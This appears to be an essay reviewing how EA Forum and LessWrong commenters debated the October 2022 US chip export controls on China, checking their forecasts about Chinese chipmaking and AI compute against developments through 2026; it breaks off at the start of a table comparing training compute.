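# The EA Forum and LessWrong debate over the October 2022 US chip export controls

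## The October 2022 controls and the forum threads about them

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricted the sale to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the tools for making them. For years BIS had tried to keep such technology from the Chinese military while letting ordinary Chinese companies buy it. The October 2022 controls largely abandoned that distinction. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, interpreted the controls as an attempt to fatally damage China's capacity to manufacture semiconductors.

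Within days, people were arguing about the rules on LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong grew out of a community interested in human rationality, and the EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Both sites regularly discuss the dangers of advanced AI, and many of their writers regard it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The LessWrong discussion took place under aogara's *US restricts GPU sales to China* (2022). A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip used for most AI work. Stephen Clare, posting as poppinfresh (2022), started the EA Forum discussion on 14 October with *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*. Participants debated whether the controls would wreck China's chip industry, how far they would hold back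 Chinese AI, and whether holding it back would make the world safer, and several made forecasts.

### Four chokepoints

Both threads drew on Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. His CSIS paper *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) describes four chokepoints, stages of the chip supply chain that American firms dominate so heavily that Washington can cut a customer off. They are AI chips, chip design software, chipmaking equipment, and the components of that equipment. Clare adopted these four categories in a few short paragraphs.

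The October rules restricted chip sales to China and also obstructed the routes by which China might replace the chips it had lost. The second part answered an objection that critics had raised after news broke on 1 September that the Commerce Department was blocking two American chip designers, Nvidia and AMD, from selling their best AI chips to China. The critics said this would help China. Nvidia had about 95 percent of AI chip sales there, and Chinese designers could not win customers away from it. A ban would send them those customers, along with the revenue they needed to catch up. Allen thought this reasoning was sound for a ban on chips alone.

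The rules require a licence for any sale to China of chips above a performance threshold, and BIS presumes that it will refuse. The ban includes civilian buyers because of what China calls military-civil fusion, a policy of making commercial technology available to the armed forces. Allen's example of the older, narrower approach is from 2015, when the US stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to China's National University of Defense Technology. The university went on building leading supercomputers with banned Intel processors that it obtained through shell companies. Allen wrote that the new ban covered even an American company's data centre in China. However, Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, the BIS briefing on the rule, promised case-by-case review for facilities of companies from the US and allied countries.

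A Chinese company without Nvidia's chips could try to design its own. Engineers use specialised software to lay out the billions of transistors on a modern chip, and three firms based mainly in the US dominate the market for that software. Clare reported that the regulations ban companies from providing it to Chinese firms. Allen described a narrower restriction. Roughly 28 Chinese organisations on Commerce Department blacklists already faced a presumption of denial when they tried to buy the software. The new policy dealt with firms that used pirated copies or copies bought earlier by stopping factories outside China from making their high-end AI chips.

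The remaining option was to make the chips inside China, with old software if necessary. But the rules cut off equipment for advanced chip factories, or fabs. For logic chips, which do computation, the restrictions started at the 16- or 14-nanometre node. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and newer nodes have smaller numbers. Intel had begun mass production at 14 nanometres in 2014. According to Allen, SMIC, China's most advanced logic manufacturer, got there only in 2022, and the US now blocked even older equipment from reaching the SMIC plant that made these chips. Washington had traditionally tried to keep China two generations behind. Allen read the new policy as an attempt to push China back below the level it had already reached.

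As a last resort, China could build the chipmaking machines itself, so the rules also restrict components for them. Allen considered this the most durable of the four American advantages, because Chinese toolmakers would have to repeat about seven decades of work.

Two further provisions extend the reach of the controls. The first bars "US persons" from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, even where the goods involved are outside US export law. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. The provision matters because chipmaking tools need constant on-site advice, troubleshooting and repairs from the supplier's engineers.

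The other is the foreign direct product rule, under which the US claims jurisdiction over goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. Every advanced fab uses some American equipment, so the claim covers practically every advanced chip. A manufacturer that ignores the rule risks losing its supply of tools. On the EA Forum, the long-standing LessWrong writer Wei Dai gave the example of Huawei's Ascend 910, a Chinese AI processor that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had been making but no longer could.

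### The chip threshold and the A100

Kendler gave the main technical limits and the dates on which they took effect.

| Target | Limit | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and 600 gigabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth | 21 October 2022 |
| Supercomputers | 100 petaflops at 64 bits within a set physical volume | 21 October 2022 |
| Fabs for logic chips | 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors | 7 October 2022 |
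| Fabs for DRAM (short-term memory) | 18 nanometres half-pitch or less | 7 October 2022 |
| Fabs for NAND (long-term storage) | 128 layers or more | 7 October 2022 |
| US persons supporting such fabs | The same three fab limits | 12 October 2022 |

The rule applies to an AI chip only if it meets two thresholds, one for processing performance and one for interconnect bandwidth. Processing performance is the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do per second, measured here on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. Interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters because training a large model in a reasonable time takes thousands of chips, which must keep passing intermediate results to one another and sit idle when the links are slow.

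Nvidia's A100 was the standard data-centre chip at the time. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 4 percent above the rule's threshold of 300 trillion, and its interconnect runs at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the threshold. The close fit suggests that the drafters had this chip in mind, and *AI Chips Spark International Tension* described the rule as covering chips on a par with the A100. Because the A100 only just met both conditions, a seller could avoid the rule by lowering either number, and Nvidia soon offered China the A800, with its interconnect cut to 400 gigabytes per second.

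Readers could easily miss the second condition, as one LessWrong commenter did at first. The commenter compared chips at 32 bits, where the A100 performs 19 trillion operations per second and Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, more than 80 trillion. On those figures the rule seemed to ban gaming cards going back to about 2019. The commenter then corrected this, writing that interconnect would decide which chips were covered and that gaming cards fall short on it. Another participant wrote that Nvidia's professional cards have three ports for its fast linking cables, the older RTX 3090 has one, and the 4090 has none. According to Allen, the government made this distinction deliberately, because officials wanted to catch chips built for data centres and leave those in games consoles alone.

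Allen also reported that the administration meant to keep the numerical limits fixed. A fixed limit becomes more restrictive over time because the best chips elsewhere keep improving while the best chip China may legally import does not.

### Why these readers cared about compute

In this literature, compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. A rough estimate is the speed of each chip times the number of chips times the training time. A thousand A100s, each performing 312 trillion operations per second, would perform about 8 × 10²³ operations in 30 days (2.6 million seconds) at full speed. Real training runs get fewer operations from the same hardware.

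The quantity mattered to forum readers because of scaling, the practice of improving models by training them with more compute and more data. The pseudonymous essayist gwern, who wrote the longest comments in the LessWrong thread, conceded that only a minority of AI researchers were interested in scaling, but maintained that it was most of the research that would matter. Others had reached a similar view independently. *Review of AI Alignment Progress* (2023), a blog post that links to the thread, refers to accumulating evidence that intelligence is "compute-intensive".

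If that is right, whoever controls the chips can influence the course of AI. Advanced chips are easier to control than algorithms because they are physical goods from a handful of suppliers, while algorithms can spread as text. This is the reasoning behind compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring access to compute. One commenter in *US restricts GPU sales to China* imagined a regime modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, which young people concerned about AI would bring about by joining the national-security bureaucracies of Washington, London and Paris. The October 2022 controls restricted access to compute on a large scale, though for reasons of military rivalry.

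### What the two posts set out to do

aogara wrote quickly, before the Commerce Department had put out its official press release, and relied on long extracts from the *New York Times*. The post covers the restrictions, the surrounding policy, China's possible responses and the benefits to the United States. Its author placed the controls beside the CHIPS Act, which Congress had passed that summer with about $52 billion for American chipmaking, and saw in the two together a strategy of decoupling, the deliberate reduction of economic and technological ties with China. On retaliation aogara was unsure, but doubted that a Chinese ban on chip exports would hurt, since the US did not seem to depend on Chinese GPUs. Existential risk gets only a couple of sentences at the end. aogara expected that slowing Chinese AI would count as good from that point of view, with the reservation that a China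 less reliant on American chips might be harder to influence at a critical moment.

In the comments, gwern responded in mid-October to reports that foreign suppliers were withdrawing staff and support from Chinese fabs. gwern raised the possibility of an industrial collapse and kept a running list of news links as evidence. A second long comment, from about 26 November, reviewed the situation after what gwern counted as "a month and a week" and considered why Beijing had not yet announced a rescue.

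Clare's post summarises Allen and then sets out three groups of questions for other people to work on, because Clare had been surprised to find so little discussion of what the controls meant for other global risks. Clare describes the post as quickly written. It received 161 karma, the forum's voting score.

- **AI progress.** When, if ever, will China's AI capacity catch up with that of the US, and how does the date compare with forecasts for advanced AI? Clare thought much depended on whether allies joined the blockade and on how well the Chinese government and companies responded. The controls might even give rise to a powerful and wholly separate Chinese AI industry. Clare could not say whether to measure the delay in years or decades.
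- **Conflict.** Does decoupling make war more likely? It lowers the cost of breaking off trade, which points towards yes. But if the dangerous moment comes when one power overtakes another, and the controls postpone that moment, they might reduce the danger. Clare found the evidence that trade promotes peace surprisingly mixed and left the net effect open.
- **Cooperation on other risks.** How far do hostile moves in national security spoil joint work on climate change, pandemic prevention or the governance of space? Clare did not regard cooperation as a cure for everything, but thought some problems could not do without it.

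The remark about allies identified a real weakness. The US had consulted its partners and then acted alone, and two months later Lawfare was still discussing the trade-off between acting immediately and taking the time to persuade them to join.

### First reactions

In the highest-scoring comment under Clare's post, on 16 October, Wei Dai had no good answers to its questions but was "impressed and surprised" by how decisive and comprehensive the policy was. Wei Dai inferred that somebody in government had thought through how to do the most damage to Chinese AI and semiconductors with the least harm to everyone else, in contrast to recent American policy on COVID, energy and money. Allen gives this view some support, calling the policy astutely targeted, but lists many gaps. The chip designer Cambricon, which had customers that supplied the Chinese military, was not on the blacklist. Chinese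 companies could still buy restricted chips for data centres in other countries and smuggle some of them home. BIS also had far more enforcement work without a budget to match.

Allen had concluded that the administration "believes the hype" about the transformative potential of AI, and Clare had remarked that the sentiment would feel familiar to readers of the forum. Within hours, Charles He warned against reading too much into the word "transformative". On the forum, "transformative AI" is a term associated with the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky and means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Charles He thought it very unlikely that officials had anything like that in mind. He pointed out that businesses called all sorts of projects transformative, including the property company Zillow's scheme to buy and resell houses by algorithm. Another commenter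 disagreed, saying that the US government believed in transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense and wanted to bring it about.

The official record supports He. Kendler justified the controls by citing the use of AI in military planning and logistics, electronic warfare, facial-recognition surveillance, and disinformation. When someone asked what definition of AI the rule relied on, the reply was that the controls are based on the chip's technical parameters, not on any definition of AI. Kendler did quote large claims for AI from the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that Congress had set up. But aogara had already noted with disappointment in the same EA Forum thread that the report left out existential risk.

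## Would China's chip industry collapse?

In mid-October 2022, gwern made the gloomiest forecast in the LessWrong thread, writing that the past few days' news, taken at face value, sounded like the collapse of China's semiconductor industry. The comment included no probability, and gwern asked other readers whether the reporting had missed some mitigating factor.

### How the collapse would happen

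The argument began with the maintenance of lithography machines, which fabs use to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. gwern understood from the news that ASML had withdrawn all support from its Chinese customers, and that American employees of Chinese chip firms had stopped work overnight. gwern presumed that the lost support included updates, replacement parts and repairs, without which a fab can run only until something important breaks.

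Chinese chipmakers would lose orders next. YMTC, China's largest memory-chip maker, had been about to supply flash memory for iPhones sold in China, and Apple had finished certifying its 128-layer chips. One source told the newspaper Nikkei that Apple might eventually buy up to 40 percent of the flash memory for all iPhones from YMTC. Apple then froze the plan. gwern believed YMTC had been counting on this business to pay for its fab.

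Firms that lost equipment, staff and customers together would go bankrupt and bring down other firms that depended on them. gwern doubted that China's weakening economy could sustain the industry for long. Creditors would sell off the machines and the engineers would scatter. China had spent decades and more than $100 billion building the industry, and reviving it years later would be "more like starting from scratch than turning on an idle car."

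The links gwern collected supported the early steps. Biren, a Chinese GPU designer, laid off a third of its staff after TSMC stopped shipping its chips. Venture capital dried up, and SMIC halved its investments. Bloomberg reported that many companies had told the industry ministry in emergency meetings that the controls would doom them. YMTC stopped expanding and asked American toolmakers to return its down payments. When the US put YMTC on a trade blacklist in December, the research firm TrendForce predicted that the company might have to leave the market for advanced flash memory by 2024.

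One headline on the list was evidence against a collapse. It said the ban on Americans helping Chinese chip firms was narrower than people had feared. gwern also gave a reason for doubt in the original comment, writing that embargoes are "one-shot weapons" that can be very effective at first but neutralise themselves later. If so, a collapse would have to happen before the industry could replace what it had lost.

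### The missing bailout

By late November gwern thought that the embargo was holding. The Biden administration had not softened it, ASML and TSMC seemed to be enforcing it, and Chinese designers were slowing down their own chips in the hope that TSMC would still make them. The damage was large, though a worldwide slump in the chip business made it hard to measure. gwern could not yet tell whether a collapse would follow or only a hard recession. Companies still had cash, stockpiles and working machines, so their survival after a month was little evidence against a collapse. gwern compared China to Russia, where nine months of embargo had produced no dramatic headlines but had gradually depleted the stock of precision missiles.

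This made the forecast hard to refute in 2022. It is easier to test now, because few companies have the cash or spare parts to last four years.

gwern was surprised that Beijing had not announced a rescue, since more subsidies were widely expected. According to Bloomberg, officials had instead told the chipmakers that domestic demand would be enough to keep them going. gwern also reasoned that the companies would not be laying off engineers if they expected billions in state money.

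gwern could think of only three options for Xi Jinping: bail the industry out, accept defeat or invade Taiwan. Setting invasion aside as too extreme, gwern considered why Xi might accept defeat. Earlier chip crises, at Huawei and in Russia, had involved shortages of ordinary chips, so they had taught Xi nothing about the value of advanced ones. He was hostile to software companies. And he might never see the harm. Missile engineers without good GPUs would run their simulations at a lower resolution, and nobody would trouble Beijing with the matter. Another commenter wondered whether the government, facing COVID and a property crisis, simply lacked the money.

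On 13 December Reuters reported that China was preparing a support package of more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion). Most of it would fund a 20 percent subsidy on purchases of Chinese chipmaking equipment. gwern, evidently relieved, added the news to the November comment and remarked that firms that could not survive on that much did not deserve to. The news undercut the theory of Xi's surrender less than three weeks after gwern proposed it. gwern had called the theory a hypothesis, and later added a note asking "hostile future readers" to remember that. One commenter had the impression that even $143 billion was "too little, too late".

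### Forecasts about catching up

gwern thought that a Chinese government bent on dominance should pay whatever it cost to catch up, as the United States had done for the atomic bomb. A commenter who disagreed put China's chance of having a world-leading fab at less than 1 percent in 10 years and less than 5 percent in 20, no matter what Beijing did. China had an economy of $18 trillion, against $58 trillion for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the US and its allies could outspend it on subsidies of their own. The commenter called the figures "off the cuff" and was open to changing them.

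Elsewhere in the thread, one commenter expected the controls to help Chinese chipmakers, whose efforts so far had failed "pretty pathetically", by giving them a large captive market at home. Another replied that advanced chipmaking was a "world ability". It requires Dutch lithography machines, which need German lenses, as well as other products from Japan and the United States, and the United States could pressure nearly all the suppliers. This second commenter thought China would more likely than not never make AI chips as efficient as those Nvidia and Google were designing in 2022.

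Another participant pointed out that SMIC had gone from 14 nanometres to a 7-nanometre chip that July, two years after the Trump administration blacklisted it. The participant did not draw a firm conclusion, but this was the best evidence in the thread that technical progress was possible under sanctions. Another suggestion was that China might concentrate on older kinds of chip, at 28 nanometres and above, and stop pursuing the most advanced ones for a while.

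### Survival

The industry did not collapse. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its net profit more than doubled from a year earlier, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, put year-on-year revenue growth at 33.9 percent and fab utilization at 97.3 percent.

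Some companies on gwern's list of casualties have recovered too. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart 2026), an article on a small trade site, reports that Biren had revenue of $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, nearly 2,000 percent more than a year earlier. The percentage is so high mostly because Biren had been selling so little before. YMTC did not leave advanced flash memory by 2024, and by early 2025 it was selling drives with chips of about 270 layers, more than twice the 128-layer threshold in the October 2022 controls.

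gwern's chain broke early, because the supply of equipment never stopped. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a study by a chip research firm, contains an estimate that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools in 2024, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. With SMIC and the memory maker CXMT included, it would be second. The study describes how this could happen under the controls. A company puts up two buildings, one for advanced chips, which Washington has blacklisted, and one for older chips, which may import tools freely. A bridge for carrying wafers connects the two.

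Chinese customers replaced many of the lost foreign orders, and China accounted for 90.8 percent of SMIC's sales in the third quarter of 2026. In May 2024 Beijing also set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). That was a third of the sum Reuters had reported, but the fund was only one channel of state support. Nobody can tell from this record whether the industry would have survived on subsidies alone if it had been completely cut off from tools, as gwern had feared.

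### Growth

The prediction about a captive market has held up well. Nvidia dominated China's AI chip market before the controls, but by August 2026 analysts expected Chinese chips to supply 90 percent of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Huawei and Cambricon stood to gain most. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) attributed the shift to both geopolitics and Beijing's push for self-reliance.

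In 2022, chip executives were telling the ministry that they were doomed, but the mood had changed by 2024. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower*, a later EA Forum thread, quotes a podcast in which Hsu described meeting investors and technologists in Beijing and finding "quiet confidence" that nothing outsiders did would stop China's rise.

Production figures for advanced chips are less certain than SMIC's accounts, because the companies publish little. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The firm called this estimate conservative. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes a plan to increase Chinese production at 7 and 5 nanometres fivefold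 in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of only about 20,000. The figures may differ partly because SemiAnalysis estimated capacity rather than actual output.

Either way, advanced chips are a small part of SMIC's business. Its total capacity is 1.117 million wafers a month, measured in 8-inch equivalents. Advanced fabs use 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so 60,000 of them would be about an eighth of the total. SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the unexpectedly strong third quarter of 2026 to demand for AI-related chips, but his examples were power-management, controller and specialty memory chips, not AI processors. The participant who suggested concentrating on older chips described much of what SMIC later did.

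Huawei's output of AI chips has grown as well. Its 2026 plan, obtained by Bloomberg, was for about 600,000 Ascend 910C processors. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* gives a total across all models of up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* explains that these numbers include dies already in stock and depend on Huawei's own guesses about how many will work. Because some of the stock came from TSMC, early Ascend production overstates what Chinese fabs could do. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that the TSMC stock would run out within nine months.

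By September 2026 Huawei had brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. Peddie (2026) noted in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei also admitted it could not meet demand.

### Catching up

In a later EA Forum exchange, one participant who had researched Chinese chipmaking expected China to make decent AI chips, but in smaller numbers, at higher cost and with worse performance than TSMC's. This prediction has been roughly accurate.

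China's most advanced production process is SMIC's N+3, which Huawei uses for its Kirin 9030 phone processor. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took the processor apart and compared it with a chip made on TSMC's N6 process. The two processes fit about the same number of transistors into a given area. N6 dates from 2020 and the Kirin 9030 reached customers in late 2025, so SMIC was about five years behind TSMC, up from about four when SMIC's first 7-nanometre chip appeared.

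SMIC got this far without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the technology used to make the leading chips. EUV machines use light of a very short wavelength to print fine, closely spaced lines directly. SMIC has only the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which cannot do this, so it has to build up the pattern in stages. For the smallest transistor features, it prints lines 128 nanometres apart, then repeatedly coats and etches to turn each line into four, which reduces the spacing to 32 nanometres. Every added stage costs money and can introduce more errors.

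The finished chip performs about as well as the chips in the best Android phones of three years earlier. It falls furthest behind in power consumption. Ahmad and Wagner found that one of Apple's small, low-power cores does 20 percent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does about 5.4 times as much work per watt. Part of this gap comes from Huawei's design and the rest from the manufacturing process. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, by TechInsights, another firm that takes chips apart, also places N+3 well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes.

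Huawei kept selling phones despite all this. In 2023 it returned to using its own phone processors with the Kirin 9000S, a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC and discussed in SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise*. Huawei has since shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*.

For AI chips, the gap in total computing power is much larger than the gap in technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares Huawei with Nvidia using deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's output. Its 2025 output figure for Huawei is double the highest public estimate.

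| Year | Assumed Huawei output | Share of Nvidia's total AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 chips | 5 percent |
| 2026 | 2 million chips | 4 percent |
| 2027 | 4 million chips | 2 percent |

Huawei's share falls even though its output rises fivefold, because Nvidia sells more chips each year and makes each one faster. The article argues for keeping the export controls, so its generous assumptions about Huawei work against its own case and make the comparison more convincing. The research institute Epoch AI reached a similar figure for 2026, less than 4 percent.

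Epoch AI attributes the present limit to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM, as well as Chinese supplies and slower substitutes. With only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Forum participants in 2022 wrote about lithography, GPUs and flash memory, but none identified HBM as the bottleneck. CXMT, the main Chinese maker of the underlying memory chips, is improving. Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, another Global Times report, gives September 2026 as the date for mass production of CXMT's fifth generation. But in the phones Ahmad and Wagner opened, CXMT's memory was a generation behind the Samsung memory in other units.

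Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to ease by 2030 and Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until then. That lag puts Huawei's 2026 chips roughly level with Nvidia's from 2022 or 2023, so the "world ability" forecast, which used 2022 chips as a fixed benchmark, is close to failing on raw performance. The forecast's chosen measure was efficiency, though, and Huawei's older manufacturing process still puts its chips at a disadvantage there. The underlying point about supply chains has held up better, since Chinese fabs still depend on foreign lithography machines and Huawei still wants foreign memory.

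### The odds for 2032 and 2042

To be world-leading, a fab would have to match TSMC's best process at the time in density, power consumption and cost, and make chips in volume. Four of the ten years in the first forecast have passed, and SMIC is no closer to TSMC in density than it was at the start. This favours the commenter who gave less than 1 percent, although it doesn't show whether the right probability was 1 percent or, say, 5.

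The most important thing to watch is China's effort to build an EUV machine. In 2022, SMEE, the only serious Chinese maker of lithography machines, had never mass-produced its advanced models. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took many years to get from a prototype to reliable mass production. Even if the project produces working chips by 2030, China would have to move much faster than ASML did to have a leading fab by 2032, because TSMC would also keep improving.

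Huawei is also trying to do without smaller transistors. Its LogicFolding design stacks layers of 7-nanometre-class circuits. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* describes a target of 295 million transistors per square millimetre, comparable to a future TSMC process. Hitting that target would not by itself make SMIC a leader, because two layers need roughly twice as much processed silicon as one and produce more heat in the same space. Good yields and competitive power consumption in a mass-market phone would be much stronger evidence of leadership. SMIC's 7-nanometre process still yields substantially fewer working chips per wafer than TSMC's equivalent, and JP Morgan estimated that an Ascend processor takes about eight months to make.

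The 20-year forecast looks weaker. If China has EUV machines in routine production by the early 2030s, it will have about a decade to improve them before 2042, and the commenter's estimate of less than 5 percent would be hard to defend. If SMIC is still making its most advanced chips with DUV machines then, the commenter's pessimism will look justified for 2042 as well.

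## Would Chinese AI fall behind?

The people arguing over China's fabs also disagreed about its AI models. gwern again made the bleakest forecast, writing in October 2022 that Chinese AI research would "stagnate at present Chinchilla-level runs". *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, to show that developers had been training overly large models on too little text. Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train, so gwern's forecast can be checked by comparing that figure with the compute used to train later Chinese models.

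By late November gwern expected a slower decline. Chinese labs could keep using their existing clusters, but these would limit the size of their models, and computing would cost them several times more. They would keep publishing respectable-looking papers and borrowing public models from the West, while anyone who wanted to work on the future of the field would leave. gwern thought the research would gradually become irrelevant without political leaders noticing.

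On the EA Forum, aogara expected the controls to slow Chinese AI by "a few years". A LessWrong commenter thought any slowdown would last only two to five years, arguing that performance per unit of cost is what matters and that a country making its own chips does not pay Nvidia's profit margin of roughly 80 percent. Another participant guessed Chinese chipmaking was about six years behind. That gap was enormous while chip performance doubled every year, but it would shrink if progress at the leading edge stalled. Clare was unsure whether the delay would last years or decades.

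### The CodeGeeX calculation

Sceptics of the controls had one striking example, a code-writing model called CodeGeeX that researchers at Tsinghua University, the start-up Zhipu AI and Huawei had released in September 2022. One commenter wrote that it would have been state of the art two years earlier, and that its developers had used Chinese chips and a Chinese software framework. Another estimated its training compute:

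2.56 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 1,536 chips × 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This would put CodeGeeX ahead of Chinchilla, which the commenter found impressive and "perhaps concerning". But the calculation assumes every chip runs at full speed all the time. The commenter acknowledged that the useful total might be lower, since it is easier to put arithmetic units on a chip than to keep them in use.

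A better estimate starts from the model itself. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *CodeGeeX*, report 13 billion parameters and 850 billion tokens:

6 × 13 × 10⁹ × 850 × 10⁹ ≈ 6.6 × 10²² FLOP

The same formula gives 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. CodeGeeX therefore used about a ninth of Chinchilla's compute and a fifteenth of the commenter's figure.

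The chips were even less busy than that suggests. The commenter's 2.6 million seconds is one month, but the run took two, so the cluster did only about 3 percent of the work it theoretically could have. Huawei's chips and software were new, and the team had to solve many engineering problems during training. Tuning raised the speed from 24.2 to 54.3 billion tokens a day, which was still only about 12 percent of the theoretical maximum. At that speed, training on 850 billion tokens would have taken 16 days, so the cluster must have run slowly or stood idle for much of the two months.

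Wei Dai objected that the processors were Ascend 910s, which TSMC could no longer make for Huawei. CodeGeeX thus showed that Chinese researchers could train a fairly large model on a Chinese-designed chip, but not that China could make the chips. aogara thought CodeGeeX was pretty good evidence that export bans would fail to slow China, but still thought the chokepoints in the supply chain could delay it by a few years.

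### Loopholes

gwern worried about the exemption for gaming cards. According to *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, an EA Forum primer, the controls were meant to cut off the equipment needed for large training runs. Few people had ever had a reason to speed up the slow links between gaming cards, but a Chinese lab that could buy any number of RTX 4090s and no A100s would have a strong incentive to invent faster connections, or training methods that need less communication, even at a heavy cost in efficiency.

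Chips with slower interconnects, such as Nvidia's A800, were another way around the rule, as was the grey market. gwern thought a determined buyer could assemble a respectably sized cluster over some years, one GPU at a time. One participant found Chinese online vendors still selling H100s, the successor to the A100, for about $27,000, the normal international price.

A counterargument was that the controls' fixed threshold would become more restrictive over time. gwern compared the threshold to a raised hand and the words "Thus far, and no further!"

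### How the rules changed

Nvidia followed the A800 with the H800, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but an interconnect cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS closed this route in October 2023 by dropping the interconnect condition. The revised rule limited total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The new limit of 4,800 matches the old one of 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so the A800 and H800 both exceeded it. The RTX 4090 did too, so Nvidia made a slower version for China.

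Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had much less arithmetic power but fast memory, which made it useful for running finished models. The Trump administration blocked it in April 2025, agreed to allow sales in July, and in August arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue. Later that year, after a summit with Xi, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, and in January 2026 the US began reviewing applications to sell it individually. The H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, more than three times the 2022 limit. The threshold had tightened for three years, as gwern expected, before the US made this exception.

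Few of the chips reached mainland China. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described July deliveries as negligible. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the first significant deliveries came in August, but most of each buyer's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, reported that about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing, seeking to reduce dependence on American technology, was withholding approval. Nvidia then stopped shipping without explanation. Forecasters in 2022 had not allowed for China refusing chips that the US was willing to sell.

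Smuggling supplied more chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, a gap Allen had pointed out in 2022. BIS addressed it only in November 2026, with a new rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's stated purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre providing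 more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster on paper. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

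### Did training runs stagnate?

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The formula uses the smaller number. Alibaba released Qwen3-235B in April 2025. The table compares both with the models of 2022, including PaLM, Google's largest language model that year.

| Model | Year | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
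|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGeeX | 2022 | 13 billion | 850 billion | 6.6 × 10²² |
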